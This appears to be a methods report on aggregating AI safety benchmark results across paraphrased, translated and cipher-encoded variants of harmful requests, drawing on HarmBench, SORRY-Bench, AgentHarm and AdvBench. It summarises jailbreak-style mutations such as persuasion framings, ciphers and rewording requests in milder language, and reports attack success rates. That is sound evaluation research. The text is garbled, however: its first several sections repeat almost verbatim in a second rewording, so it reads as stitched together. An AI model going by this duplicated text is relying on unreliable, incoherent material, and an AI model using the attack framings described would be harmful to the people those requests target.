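# Aggregating safety test results across paraphrased versions of the same request

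## How a few requests become many test prompts

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that answer written prompts. Their developers train them to refuse some prompts, such as requests for help with fraud or for a threat to send to a colleague. A safety test checks how well this training worked. Testers send the model a list of harmful prompts, judge whether each answer helped, and report the share that did.

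Safety test sets often contain several versions of the same request. A request for a phishing email can appear as a command, as a question, in slang, in Tamil and inside a story, and each version counts as a prompt. A set of several thousand prompts may contain only a few hundred distinct requests. The obvious way to combine the results into one number, a plain average over prompts, gives the most weight to the requests with the most versions.

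### Four levels and two averages

A *base request* is the harmful thing that somebody asks for, regardless of how it is worded. Its *variants* are the original wording, paraphrases, translations and reframings. All the variants of one base request make up a *family* (statisticians say cluster), and the number of variants is the *family size*. Each variant goes to the model, which returns a *sampled response*, so called because the model picks its words partly at random and may answer differently next time. A *judge*, either a person or another model, then reads the response and gives a verdict of harmful or not harmful.

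Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a set of 510 harmful behaviours for testing attacks on LLMs, put this chain into one formula:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the base request, and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the variants that an attack method $g$ produces for it. $f_T(x_i)$ is the response of model $f$ to $x_i$, cut off after $T$ tokens (word pieces). The judge $c$ returns 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. The result is a *harm rate*, the share of tested items that the judge marks as harmful. When the prompts are attacks, researchers call it the attack success rate, or ASR. The formula gives the harm rate for one behaviour's family of variants, but doesn't specify how to combine the rates of 510 families.

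The model's response and the judge's verdict also add noise. Mazeika and colleagues had each model always choose its most likely next token, so that every variant has exactly one response. Even so, with the text-matching judges of earlier papers, the choice of cut-off could change the ASR by up to 30 percent. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 unchanged requests five times to each of two models at temperature 0, the least random setting. For one of the models, DeepSeek-V3, 98 percent of the repeated responses differed in wording, but the judge's verdict never changed for either model.

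The judge is less reliable than the sampling. It matched a human annotator well (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86), and a second judge model from another company agreed with it on 95.2 percent of 250 responses. But the two judges still disagreed on 12 responses, which is a lot given that each found only about 20 harmful ones.

There are two valid ways to average results across several families. The *pooled rate* counts every prompt equally, so it describes the prompts in the file. The *request-weighted rate* is the mean of the families' harm rates, so it counts every family equally and describes the underlying requests. Suppose one request has eight variants, six of which draw harmful answers, and another has two variants, neither of which does. The pooled rate is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. The request-weighted rate is the mean of 75 percent and 0 percent,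 or 37.5 percent.

### Why testers add variants, and how they make them

The best reason to add variants is that wording changes what models do, in no predictable direction. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful help on 7.6 percent of requests in the original English and 13.5 percent in Chinese, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 14.9 percent in English to 7.8 percent in Chinese. Depending on the model, between 5 and 13 percent of requests drew a safe answer in the original wording but a harmful one in at least one of four rewordings, so testing only the original wording would have missed them.

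Testers also want to cover the languages and styles that people write in. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expanded 200 HarmBench behaviours into a test collection in 60 languages, part of the MSafeTemp dataset. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, complied with none of the 200 English originals but with 13.7 percent of the translated variants. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied less often in translation than in English (5.3 against 13.0 percent).

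Another reason to reword requests is to get more prompts, since rewording an old harmful request takes less work than writing a new one. The 200 behaviours became 216,486 prompts, including harmless controls, and Neuwinger and colleagues openly say that the scale comes from varying each seed rather than from collecting more seeds. I would not give this reason much weight, because another wording of an old request usually adds less evidence than a new request would.

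## How a few requests become many test prompts

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that answer written prompts. Their developers train them to refuse harmful prompts, such as requests for help with fraud or for a threat to send to a colleague. A safety test checks how well this training worked. Testers send the model a list of harmful prompts, judge whether each answer helped, and report the share that did.

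The prompts in a safety test set are often versions of the same request. A request for a phishing email can appear as a command, as a question, in slang, in Tamil and inside a story, and each version counts as a separate prompt. A set of several thousand prompts may contain only a few hundred distinct requests. Averaging the results over all prompts, the obvious way to get a single score, gives the most weight to the requests with the most versions.

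### Four levels and two averages

A *base request* is the harmful thing someone asks for, apart from its wording. Its *variants* are the original wording and any paraphrases, translations, or reframings. All the variants of one base request make up a *family* (statisticians say cluster), and the number of variants is the *family size*. Each variant is sent to the model, which returns a *sampled response*, so called because the model picks its words partly at random and may answer differently next time. A *judge*, either a person or another model, then reads the response and gives a verdict of harmful or not harmful.

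Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a set of 510 harmful behaviours for testing attacks on LLMs, put this chain into one formula:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the base request, $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the variants that an attack method $g$ produces for it, $f_T(x_i)$ is the response of model $f$, cut off after $T$ tokens (word pieces), and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. The result is a *harm rate*, the share of tested items that the judge marks as harmful. When the prompts are attacks, researchers call it the attack success rate, or ASR. The formula gives the harm rate for one behaviour, and so for one family, but does not specify how to combine the rates of 510 families.

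The model's response and the judge's verdict also add noise. Mazeika and colleagues had each model always output its most likely next token, so every variant has exactly one response. Even so, with the text-matching judges of earlier papers, the choice of cut-off could change the ASR by up to 30 percent. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 unchanged requests to each of two models five times at temperature 0, the least random setting. The wording of the responses differed in 98 percent of the repeats for one model, DeepSeek-V3, but the judge's verdict never changed for either model.

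Verdicts are less reliable than that result suggests. The judge in this experiment matched a human annotator well (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86), and a second judge model from another company agreed with it on 95.2 percent of 250 responses. But the two judges disagreed on 12 responses, which is a lot given that each found only about 20 harmful.

With several families, there are two natural averages. The *pooled rate* counts every prompt equally, so it describes the prompts in the file. The *request-weighted rate* is the mean of the families' harm rates. It counts every family equally, so it describes the requests behind the prompts. Suppose one request has eight variants, six of which draw harmful answers, and another has two variants, neither of which does. The pooled rate is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. The request-weighted rate is the mean of 75 percent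 and 0 percent, or 37.5 percent.

### Why testers add variants, and how they make them

The best reason to add variants is that wording affects how models respond, in no predictable direction. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful help on 7.6 percent of the requests in their original English and 13.5 percent in Chinese, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 14.9 to 7.8 percent. Testing only the original wording would have missed the 5 to 13 percent of requests, depending on the model, that drew a safe answer in that wording but a harmful one in at least one of four rewordings.

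Testers also want to cover the languages and styles that people write in. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expanded 200 HarmBench behaviours into a test collection in 60 languages, part of the MSafeTemp dataset. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, complied with none of the 200 English originals but with 13.7 percent of the translated variants. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied less often in translation (5.3 percent) than in English (13.0 percent).

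Rewording also produces a large test set quickly, since it is faster to reword an old harmful request than to write a new one. The 200 behaviours became 216,486 prompts, including harmless control prompts, and Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that the scale comes from varying each seed rather than from collecting more seeds. Size alone is a weak reason to reword requests, because another wording of an old request usually adds less evidence than a new request would.

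The number of variants per request depends partly on how testers make them. Some write them by hand, as Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues did for *AgentHarm* (2024), a test of LLM agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search and email), after trying LLM-generated tasks and finding them unrealistic. Templates scale better. In MSafeTemp, a model finds the few words that make a prompt harmful and replaces them with labelled slots, such as one for an illicit substance. The rest of the prompt is harmless enough for a model to translate without refusing, and the pipeline then fills the slots in the target language.

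A well-trained LLM asked to paraphrase a harmful request may decline or water it down, so the most objectionable requests risk ending up with the fewest or mildest variants. Translation software avoids this problem because it converts whatever it receives. Zhou and colleagues produced three of their four rewordings without an LLM: a paraphrase made by translating the request into another language and back, a Chinese translation, and a programmed mixture of English and Chinese.

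Automated search can also produce test prompts. Mazeika and colleagues list several attack methods that optimise a prompt toward the harmful behaviour, some of which use an LLM to do the optimising. Paraphrases that a person wrote before the test give evidence about the effect of wording, whereas a search keeps prompts because they worked, at least on the model it used. A high harm rate on prompts found by search therefore partly reflects how they were selected.

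### Two suites built by expansion

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) designed *SORRY-Bench* to address an imbalance in the topics covered by earlier datasets. In ten of those datasets, they found less than a third as many tests about self-harm as about fraud. *SORRY-Bench* has ten base requests for each of 44 topics, 440 in all, each phrased as a command. The researchers applied 20 "linguistic mutations" to each request, adding 8,800 prompts. Each base request and its variants form a family of 21 prompts.

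The mutations fall into four groups. For each group, the table shows the range of changes the mutations made to two models' harm rates, in percentage points.

| Group | Mutations | Made with | GPT-4o (base rate 30%) | Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 (base rate 67%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing styles, such as slang or misspellings | 6 | GPT-4 | +2 to +19 | −13 to +30 |
| Persuasion techniques | 5 | GPT-4 | +52 to +65 | +5 to +22 |
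| Ciphers and encodings | 4 | Conversion code | −30 to +16 | −67 to −65 |
| Translations | 5 | Google Translate | −4 to +2 | −58 to +7 |

Xie and colleagues report an average called the fulfilment rate, which is the share of the 440 base requests on which the model gave substantial help, with one response per request. They ran 56 models on the base set but only some of them on the mutations, and they list the mutation results separately as differences from the base rate. The judge always compares the response with the base request, not the mutated wording, and sees an encoded or non-English response only after it has been decoded or translated into English.

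Excluding the mutations from the headline figure matters a good deal. If all 21 wordings are pooled using the published differences, GPT-4o rises from 30 to roughly 46 percent and Mistral falls from 67 to roughly 53, so the gap between them shrinks from 37 points to under ten. Every family is the same size here, so unequal weighting does not explain the change. The pooled figure measures something different and rather odd. Mistral's rate on all four ciphers is zero or close to it, most likely because the model cannot read them, and nonsense answers count as refusals.

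AgentHarm has 110 base behaviours, ten in each of 11 harm categories. Each behaviour has four versions, making 440 tasks in total: a detailed version, an open-ended version that omits some particulars, and a copy of each with a hint that names the tool to call first. These versions are hardly paraphrases, because they differ in difficulty by design. Missing particulars make a task harder, and a hint makes it easier. Andriushchenko and colleagues use 44 tasks for validation and 264 for public testing, and keep 132 private. All three numbers are divisible by four, which is consistent with keeping all the versions of a behaviour in the same split.

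The main average is a harm score. For each task, a program uses a hand-written checklist to check, for example, whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and with the right address. An agent that passes some of the checks earns partial credit. The harm score is the mean over all tasks, with the four versions pooled, and refusals are reported separately. It is therefore not quite a harm rate. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 75.5 percent of its public tasks, but it completed so little of the remaining quarter or so that its harm score was only 7.4 percent.

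SORRY-Bench and AgentHarm both date from 2024, and their published scores describe models of that time. Researchers still use the SORRY-Bench mutations. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a paper on psychologically informed refusals, tests robustness with 19 of them, leaving out only the question style. There is less evidence that AgentHarm is still used. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites it, but that shows little more than that researchers still refer to it.

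### Balanced and unbalanced expansion

In *balanced expansion*, every base request gets the same number of variants. SORRY-Bench, AgentHarm, and Zhou and colleagues' set of 370 requests in five wordings each all work this way. The pooled rate and the request-weighted rate are then equal, because averaging within equal-sized families and then across them gives the same result as averaging over all prompts. The main drawback is that results are less precise than the number of prompts suggests, since SORRY-Bench's 9,240 prompts contain only 440 base requests.

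*Unbalanced expansion* leaves families of unequal size, which can shift the average even if nobody intends it. MSafeTemp allows up to 15 harmful variants per behaviour and language, from three templates with five fillings each. It reaches 97 percent of that maximum, so filtering and failed generation removed few of them. The culturally localised variants, in which a real local group or event fills a slot, can be much less even. A judge model admitted only 27 percent of the templates to that step, and two of the 60 languages have no localised variants at all. Requests that suit local names can collect many of these variants while others get few or none. Because there are only 9,463 localised variants, against roughly 174,000 generic harmful prompts, this imbalance would have little effect on an average over all the prompts, but it could shift an average over the localised prompts alone much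 more.

Merging datasets can have the same effect without generating any new prompts, since a popular request may appear in several of them. Xie and colleagues removed duplicates from the earlier data they used, and Zhou and colleagues did the same with their requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, an older set that has accidental duplicates of its own. Searching for prompts that work can skew a set in either direction, depending on which prompts testers save. If they save only the prompts that worked, the requests that are easiest to get answered tend to have the most prompts. If they save every attempt up to the first success, the requests that are hardest to get answered tend to have the most.

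A test set can also become unbalanced after the prompts are written. Andriushchenko and colleagues left out about 16 percent of the AgentHarm tasks for Gemini models because of a software error, so Gemini's scores come from a somewhat different set of tasks than other models' scores. They also report a harm score for non-refused tasks only. Without any attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.0 percent on this measure in the public set and 37.4 percent in the private one, although its ordinary harm scores were almost equal (13.5 and 12.0 percent). The model had refused so many tasks that only about 39 public and 35 private ones remained. Each base behaviour has up to four tasks, so the remaining tasks could come from as few as ten behaviours in the public set and nine in the private one, and the behaviours the model refused least count most towards the score.

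Testers can correct for families of unequal size if each prompt is labeled with the request it came from. Every MSafeTemp record has this label, and Neuwinger and colleagues also use it to split their training and test data so that no rewording of a test request appears in training. Without these labels, someone has to work out the families from the prompts themselves.

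## Deciding which prompts count as the same request

Testers can sort prompts into families by using records kept while making the variants, or by comparing the finished prompts and grouping similar ones. Using records takes less work and is usually more accurate. But many test sets have no such records, and merging two sets creates families that neither set's records include.

### Recorded lineage

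When lineage is recorded, as in MSafeTemp, every variant carries the identifier of its base request, and sorting by that one column groups the variants. HarmBench gets the same result because its attack methods work on one behaviour at a time. Mazeika and colleagues treat rephrasing as part of an attack method and keep it out of the list of behaviours.

An identifier helps only if it identifies a specific request. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a set of 100 harmful behaviours, records the source of each one. Of these, 18 come from AdvBench, 27 come from HarmBench or its predecessor, and 55 are original. Anyone who merges this set with AdvBench can tell from the source field that the two overlap, but not which of AdvBench's 520 prompts correspond to the 18.

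Grouping prompts by lineage can also combine different requests, because an identifier records a prompt's origin rather than its current content. If a template has a slot for an illicit substance, filling it with five substances produces five prompts with the same identifier, though good answers to them might have little in common. A paraphrase also keeps its identifier when an LLM has weakened the request.

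### Grouping by similarity

Without identifiers, testers must reconstruct the families from the text. The easiest method is to look for exact matches after removing trivial differences. *REACT* (2026), a paper on steering how models reason, standardised Unicode characters, spacing and capitals before comparing its prompt sets. Two prompts appeared in both a 273-prompt subset of StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, and a pool derived from SORRY-Bench.

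Exact matching misses every paraphrase. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) checked 250 AdvBench requests against HarmBench and found no exact matches, but reading the prompts revealed related intents. The paper does not claim that the two sets are fully independent.

Finding paraphrases takes a measure of how alike two texts are. A common approach is to run each prompt through an *embedding* model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The similarity of two prompts with embeddings $u$ and $v$ is then the cosine of the angle between them:

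$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Identical texts have a similarity score of 1, and unrelated texts usually score far lower. The tester computes the score for every pair of prompts (134,940 pairs in a set of 520), picks a threshold such as 0.9, and links each pair that reaches it. In the simplest version, prompts belong to the same family if links connect them, either directly or through other prompts.

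That last step can merge unlike requests, a problem called *chaining*. Suppose prompt A asks for a phishing email in a bank's name, B asks for the email and a fake login page, and C asks only for the login page. A may be close enough to B to link, and B to C, so all three end up in one family even though A and C ask for different things. If A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and B and C do too, the similarity of A and C can be as low as 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. With one more link, it can fall to about 0.22. These are worst cases, but a large set of similar prompts offers many chances for chains to form.

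One way to limit chaining is to compare each new prompt with a single fixed member of the family. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, did this for 271,378 distinct attack texts from an online game in which players try to get past each other's LLM-guarded accounts. They measured the similarity of two texts as the number of distinct five-character sequences found in both, divided by the number found in either (the Jaccard similarity).

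Each text, in order of appearance, joined the family whose first text was most similar to it, provided the similarity was at least 0.6. A text with no such match started a new family. This produced 121,226 families, the largest with 1,667 texts. Any two members of a family have a similarity of at least 0.2 (apart from estimation error), however large the family grows. The drawback is that the families depend on which texts came first.

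Chen and colleagues also checked their threshold by having a research assistant read 160 pairs of texts without knowing which group each pair came from. All 130 pairs from within families read as edited copies of each other, and 98 percent used the same attack technique. The other 30 pairs fell into different families at a threshold of 0.6 but into the same one at 0.5, and all of these read as edited copies too, so 0.6 was slightly too strict. These families share wording rather than a base request, so the numbers do not carry over to harmful requests, but the same check can be used there. Reading 160 pairs is not much work, and it is a better guide than a threshold borrowed from another dataset.

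### How many requests AdvBench contains

AdvBench is a set of 520 short harmful instructions from 2023, and the number of distinct requests in it depends heavily on how they are counted. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) counted 24 instructions that contain the word "bomb", and *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built around US criminal law, notes that some of the bomb questions are nearly identical. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes AdvBench as "520 distinct harmful behaviors", which is clearly wrong.

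Two audits covered the whole set. Mazeika and colleagues removed prompts that duplicated others in meaning, partly by hand and partly with software. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) used embeddings from MiniLM, a small model, and tried several thresholds.

| Audit | Method | What the number counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Matching by meaning | Distinct behaviours | 58 |
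| Golchin and Wetter | Embeddings, threshold 0.99 | Prompts with at least one near-copy | over 11% |
| | Threshold 0.95 | Prompts with at least one near-copy | over 45% |
| | Threshold 0.9 | Prompts left after keeping one per group | 207 |
| | Threshold 0.85 | Prompts with no near-copy | about 11% |

The 58 behaviours and the 11 percent at 0.85 measure different things, and it is a coincidence that 58 is 11 percent of 520. Golchin and Wetter call a prompt unique if its similarity to every other prompt is below the threshold. At 0.85, about 57 AdvBench prompts are unique and the other 460 or so form groups. The count of 58 also includes those groups. For example, ten prompts made up of five pairs of paraphrases contain five distinct requests but no unique prompts.

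A threshold of 0.9 sorts the prompts into 207 families, with an average of two and a half prompts each, while a person sorting by meaning finds 58, with an average of nine. The threshold produces more than three times as many families because it joins mainly prompts with similar wording, whereas a person can join prompts that share few words.

Matching by meaning suits a request-weighted rate better, since that rate is about requests, not phrasings. I would still not treat 58 as the true number, because it comes from a table that compares HarmBench's breadth with that of earlier sets, and a loose definition of "the same request" makes the earlier sets look smaller. The embedding method is easier to repeat, but its result depends on the threshold and the embedding model.

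There is no standard score above which two prompts count as duplicates, so Golchin and Wetter ran the same comparison on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They drew samples the same size as each safety set, because a prompt is more likely to have a close match in a larger set. At a threshold of 0.85, nearly 94 percent of the GSM8K sample was unique, compared with about 11 percent of AdvBench. Repetition must explain much of this gap, but the form of the texts probably explains some of it. Many AdvBench instructions are single sentences with the same opening, such as "Write a tutorial on how to", whereas a maths problem usually describes a situation with its own names and objects. Golchin and Wetter chose MiniLM partly to reduce the effect of shared openings, though it is unlikely to remove it.

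Small changes in the threshold can also matter. At a threshold of 0.85, 16 percent of HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours had a near-copy, but at 0.9 Golchin and Wetter kept all 200.

### Changed targets, purposes and languages

Some pairs of prompts are hard even for a person to classify. AdvBench's 24 bomb prompts range from plain requests for instructions to a request about planting a bomb on a plane. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* describes them all as slight variations of one question, which fits most of them but hardly fits the request about the plane.

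*BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of systems that supervise LLMs, instructs the model that selects its prompts to treat them as duplicates if they share a core concept "despite different targets, tools, settings, or phrasing". This broad rule is reasonable for assembling a varied test set, where wrongly merging two prompts loses only one of them, but it is too broad for measuring harm rates, because a model may well help with one target and refuse another.

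A better test for that purpose is whether one judging criterion fits both prompts. Two prompts share a base request if a response that satisfies the first would also count as the harm the second asks for. This follows from HarmBench's formula, in which the judge compares every response with the same behaviour.

Under this test, a changed *target* makes a new request only if it changes the answer. Threatening letters to a colleague and a neighbour differ by only a few words, so prompts for them count as the same request. Prompts about opening a bicycle lock and a bank vault are separate requests because they need different instructions. The same rule applies to a changed *quantity*. Ten fake reviews are a writing task, but ten thousand probably call for a program. Embeddings are a poor guide here because changing one number barely changes the text.

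A prompt that changes only the stated purpose is usually a variant of the same request, since a scam email is as usable when the user says it is for a novel. But some purposes make a request legitimate, and a prompt that has become harmless no longer belongs in a family of harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of encryption functions, which developers of both security software and ransomware need. They removed or altered such dual-use requests when they built HarmBench. Grouping prompts by embedding similarity alone won't catch this difference. JailbreakBench, for example, pairs each harmful behaviour with a benign one on the same topic, and embeddings could easily link the two. Testers should therefore separate harmful prompts from harmless controls before grouping.

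A faithful *translation* is always a variant, but similarity measures may miss it. An English prompt and its Tamil translation share almost no character sequences, and MiniLM's training text was mainly English. An added *persona* can make these measures miss variants and also match unrelated requests. When a long character description precedes a short request, the description dominates the comparison, so two unrelated requests with the same persona may look more alike than the same request with and without it. The AdvBench audits addressed neither problem. Recorded lineage avoids both. Without it, testers can translate all prompts into one language and remove known persona text before comparing them.

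### Checking that a variant keeps its intent

Testers need to know whether each reworded prompt in a family still makes the original request. Golchin and Wetter check this using the tested model's response. They had GPT-5.1 reword each request in less alarming language, then judge whether the response served the original intent and how harmful it was. If the rewording had lost the intent, the response was rated safer and still counted in the average.

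A paraphrase that loses the harmful intent of the original request makes the tested model look safer, because the harmless response still counts in the results. Suppose 10 of 100 paraphrases have lost that intent, and the model gives harmful answers to 72 of the other 90. The harm rate is 72 percent with the faulty paraphrases included and 80 percent without them. If the model refuses, checking its response doesn't show whether the paraphrase kept the original intent. GPT-5.1 also wrote the paraphrases and judged the responses, so it could misread a request the same way both times.

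Judges also mistake one harm for another. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by showing several judges harmful responses to other, randomly chosen behaviours, which the judges should have rejected. Their own judge was right 93.4 percent of the time, and GPT-4 with a prompt from an earlier paper 78.7 percent. A paraphrase that has drifted in meaning is much closer to the original request than a random behaviour, so intent checks probably make more errors than these figures suggest.

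Checking the prompts before sending them avoids the problem with refusals, but a lenient check lets weakened variants through, and a strict one tends to throw out the wordings furthest from the original. Those wordings are the most likely to produce a different result, so removing them makes the family look more uniform than it is.

### How grouping sets the weights

When every family counts equally, splitting a family gives its prompts more total weight. Suppose AdvBench has 58 families and its 24 bomb prompts form one of them. Those prompts carry 1/58 of the weight, or 1.7 percent. Splitting them into two families raises this to 2/59, or 3.4 percent, and splitting them into three raises it to 3/60, or 5 percent, which is more than the 4.6 percent they have in a plain average over prompts. If a model refuses all the bomb prompts but helps with some other requests, each split lowers its harm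 rate even though its responses haven't changed.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) groups the same data in more than one way. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on narrow bad advice starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One of its test sets has 195 prompt identifiers, many of which are repeats of a question with a suffix added. Removing the suffixes leaves 75 families. Nadaf groups other measurements by a separate identifier, which gives 83 units, or by the text of the prompt, which gives 52.

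These three counts cover different sets of questions, so they are not three groupings of one dataset. The 83 units are the same 75 questions plus eight standard ones, and the 52 are the questions left after a filter removed 61 of the 195 rows. It is also unclear whether the families are made of paraphrases. One appendix calls the repeats paraphrases, but another explains that the question stays the same and only the model-written answers attached to it differ.

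The choice of unit changed the results. For one set of 700 responses, the misalignment rate was 45.4 percent when Nadaf averaged within each question first and 50.4 percent when every response counted equally. The same change lowered a baseline rate from 27.7 to 23.0 percent. Including answers on subjects close to the training data raised the first rate further, from 50.4 to 58.3 percent, a larger change than the grouping made. The experiment's main finding, that a stronger intervention produced more misalignment, held under all three ways of calculating the rate, with slopes of 2.21, 2.56 and 2.97.

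Safety testers should repeat the same analysis under several groupings of prompts. A sensible range would be exact matches only, then recorded lineage or a moderate similarity threshold, then a broad rule like the one in *BELLS-O*. Testers should fix these rules before seeing any results, because trying thresholds afterwards makes it easy to settle on a flattering one. For each grouping, they can report the number of families, the size of the largest and the harm rate. If one model does better than another under every grouping, the exact boundaries hardly matter for that comparison. If the models' ranking changes between groupings, readers need to see which families caused the change.

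### Deleting duplicates or keeping them

Many researchers keep only one prompt from each family. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), following earlier papers, uses 50 distinct AdvBench behaviours because the full set is so repetitive.

Removing duplicates can also leave most of the repetition in place. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled 1,973 prompts from five benchmarks and removed those that appeared in more than one, which left 1,946. Most of the 27 removed were probably StrongREJECT prompts, since Golchin and Wetter found 25 in that benchmark that came directly from AdvBench. AdvBench supplied about a quarter of the pool, and most of its groups of similar prompts remained. Checking each benchmark separately also misses prompts shared between benchmarks. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports checking that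 its 313 prompts are distinct from one another, but that check could not prevent overlap with AdvBench.

The alternative is to keep every variant and give each one less weight, as Nadaf does by averaging within questions first. Keeping one randomly chosen prompt per family gives the same result on average, because the chance that it gets a harmful response equals the family's harm rate, but the result is noisier. If 6 of a family's 24 variants get harmful responses, the full family scores 25 percent, while a single prompt scores either 0 or 100 percent. With 207 families like that, the choice of prompts alone would typically shift the overall rate by about 3 percentage points.

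The two methods no longer give the same result, even on average, if someone picks the prompts by quality. The instructions in *BELLS-O* are to pick the best prompts, and the clearest wording of a harmful request may also be the easiest to refuse.

Zhou and colleagues found that rewording a request changes some verdicts, which counts against Golchin and Wetter's argument that one refusal or answer is enough to test a given intent. Deleting exact copies is fine, and deleting other variants may be necessary when responses are expensive to collect. Otherwise, keeping the variants and down-weighting them is better because it preserves the evidence about wording and lets anyone who disagrees with the grouping redo the calculation with another one.

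## How large families distort the average

Giving the variants of a large family less weight changes the reported harm rate. Whether the new rate is better depends on what the tester wants to know. The pooled rate misleads only when someone uses it to measure something other than how the model responds to the prompts in the file, such as how many kinds of harmful request it will help with.

### What a harm rate estimates

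Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply ideas from statistics to attack success rates. They begin with an imaginary drug trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 percent on the standard one. Those rates are facts about the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment is better concerns patients outside it, for whom the rates are only estimates. The quantity in the wider population is the *estimand*. Doctors would learn very little from comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on the other, however many patients took part, because the estimands differ.

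A safety test also has an estimand, which Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to specify by defining what counts as harm, the conditions of the test, and a *goal distribution*, which gives the probability of each base request. An *aggregation rule* then combines the verdicts on all the attempts at one request into a single result. Their main examples concern the aggregation rule. In one, a paper's own method got hundreds of attempts per request while a rival method got only one. Families of unequal size instead distort the goal distribution.

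Let $h_i$ be the harm rate of family $i$, one of $K$ families, and let $w_i$ be the probability of its base request under the goal distribution. If the aggregation rule is a plain mean over each family's variants, the estimand is

$$\alpha=\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,h_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i=1.$$

The request-weighted rate sets every $w_i$ to $1/K$, as if all base requests were equally likely. The pooled rate sets $w_i$ to the family's share of the prompts, as if a request with 24 variants came up 24 times as often as a request with one. Distortion is the distance between a reported rate and the $\alpha$ the tester meant to measure, so either average can be distorted.

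Both averages also treat the wordings within a family as equally likely. If a family consists of one plain sentence and four versions in cipher, its harm rate mostly reflects responses to users who write in cipher, and changing the family's weight does not correct this.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which covers eight attack methods on three models, shows how much the choice of cases can change an average. Under one of its three evaluation procedures, the mean success rate is 68.3 percent. Adding the requests without any attack as a ninth case lowers the mean to 62.1 percent, which implies that the unmodified requests succeeded only about 12 percent of the time. Both means are correct, but the lower one mixes attacks with plain requests. The paper therefore concludes that reports must state which cases an average includes.

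The pooled rate is the right one when family sizes reflect how common each request is in the population of interest. Suppose a company draws 5,000 harmful prompts at random from a month of real traffic, and 600 of them ask for phishing emails. The phishing family is large because people often ask for phishing emails. The pooled rate then estimates the share of harmful prompts that get harmful answers, and giving each family equal weight would distort that estimate.

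The game logs that Chen and colleagues analysed are a complete record of this kind. Players made 415,644 attacks on each other's accounts, and 7.9 percent succeeded. A defender who wants to know how dangerous the average incoming attack is should use that figure, because it counts each attack as many times as players sent it. A rate over distinct texts would count an attack sent 500 times only once. That would be reasonable for studying the variety of attacks, but it would be a poor measure of the traffic a defender faces.

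Few safety test sets are sampled from user traffic. In a generated set, the size of a family depends on how well a template worked, how long a search ran or how much time someone spent on a topic, so family sizes don't match how often any group of users makes each request. Weighting requests equally doesn't match user traffic either, but readers can at least see what the average describes.

The same issue comes up when researchers measure what AI systems can do. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of software task that an AI completes half the time, using 228 tasks in 79 families. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines this length relative to a distribution of tasks and treats the 228 as draws from it. The same AI would have a different length under a different distribution. When fitting its curves, METR gives large families less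 weight than their number of tasks would otherwise give them.

### How far apart the two averages are

A short calculation gives the gap between the pooled rate $P$ and the request-weighted rate $R$. Let $m_i$ be the size of family $i$ and $\bar m$ the mean family size. Then

$$R=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} h_i,\qquad P=\frac{\sum_i m_i h_i}{\sum_i m_i}=\frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_i m_i h_i}{\bar m}.$$

The covariance of size and harm rate measures whether larger families tend to have higher harm rates:

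$$\mathrm{Cov}(m,h)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(m_i-\bar m)(h_i-R)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} m_i h_i-\bar m R.$$

Dividing both sides by $\bar m$ turns the right-hand side into $P-R$, so

$$P-R=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m,h)}{\bar m}.$$

The two-request example from the start of the report illustrates the formula. One family had eight variants and a harm rate of 75 percent, and the other had two variants and a harm rate of zero. The mean size is 5 and the mean rate is 37.5 percent. The larger family is 3 variants and 37.5 points above those means, and the smaller family is below them by the same amounts, so the covariance is 3 × 37.5 = 112.5. Dividing by the mean size of 5 gives 22.5 points, which is the gap between the pooled rate of 60 percent and the mean rate of 37.5 percent.

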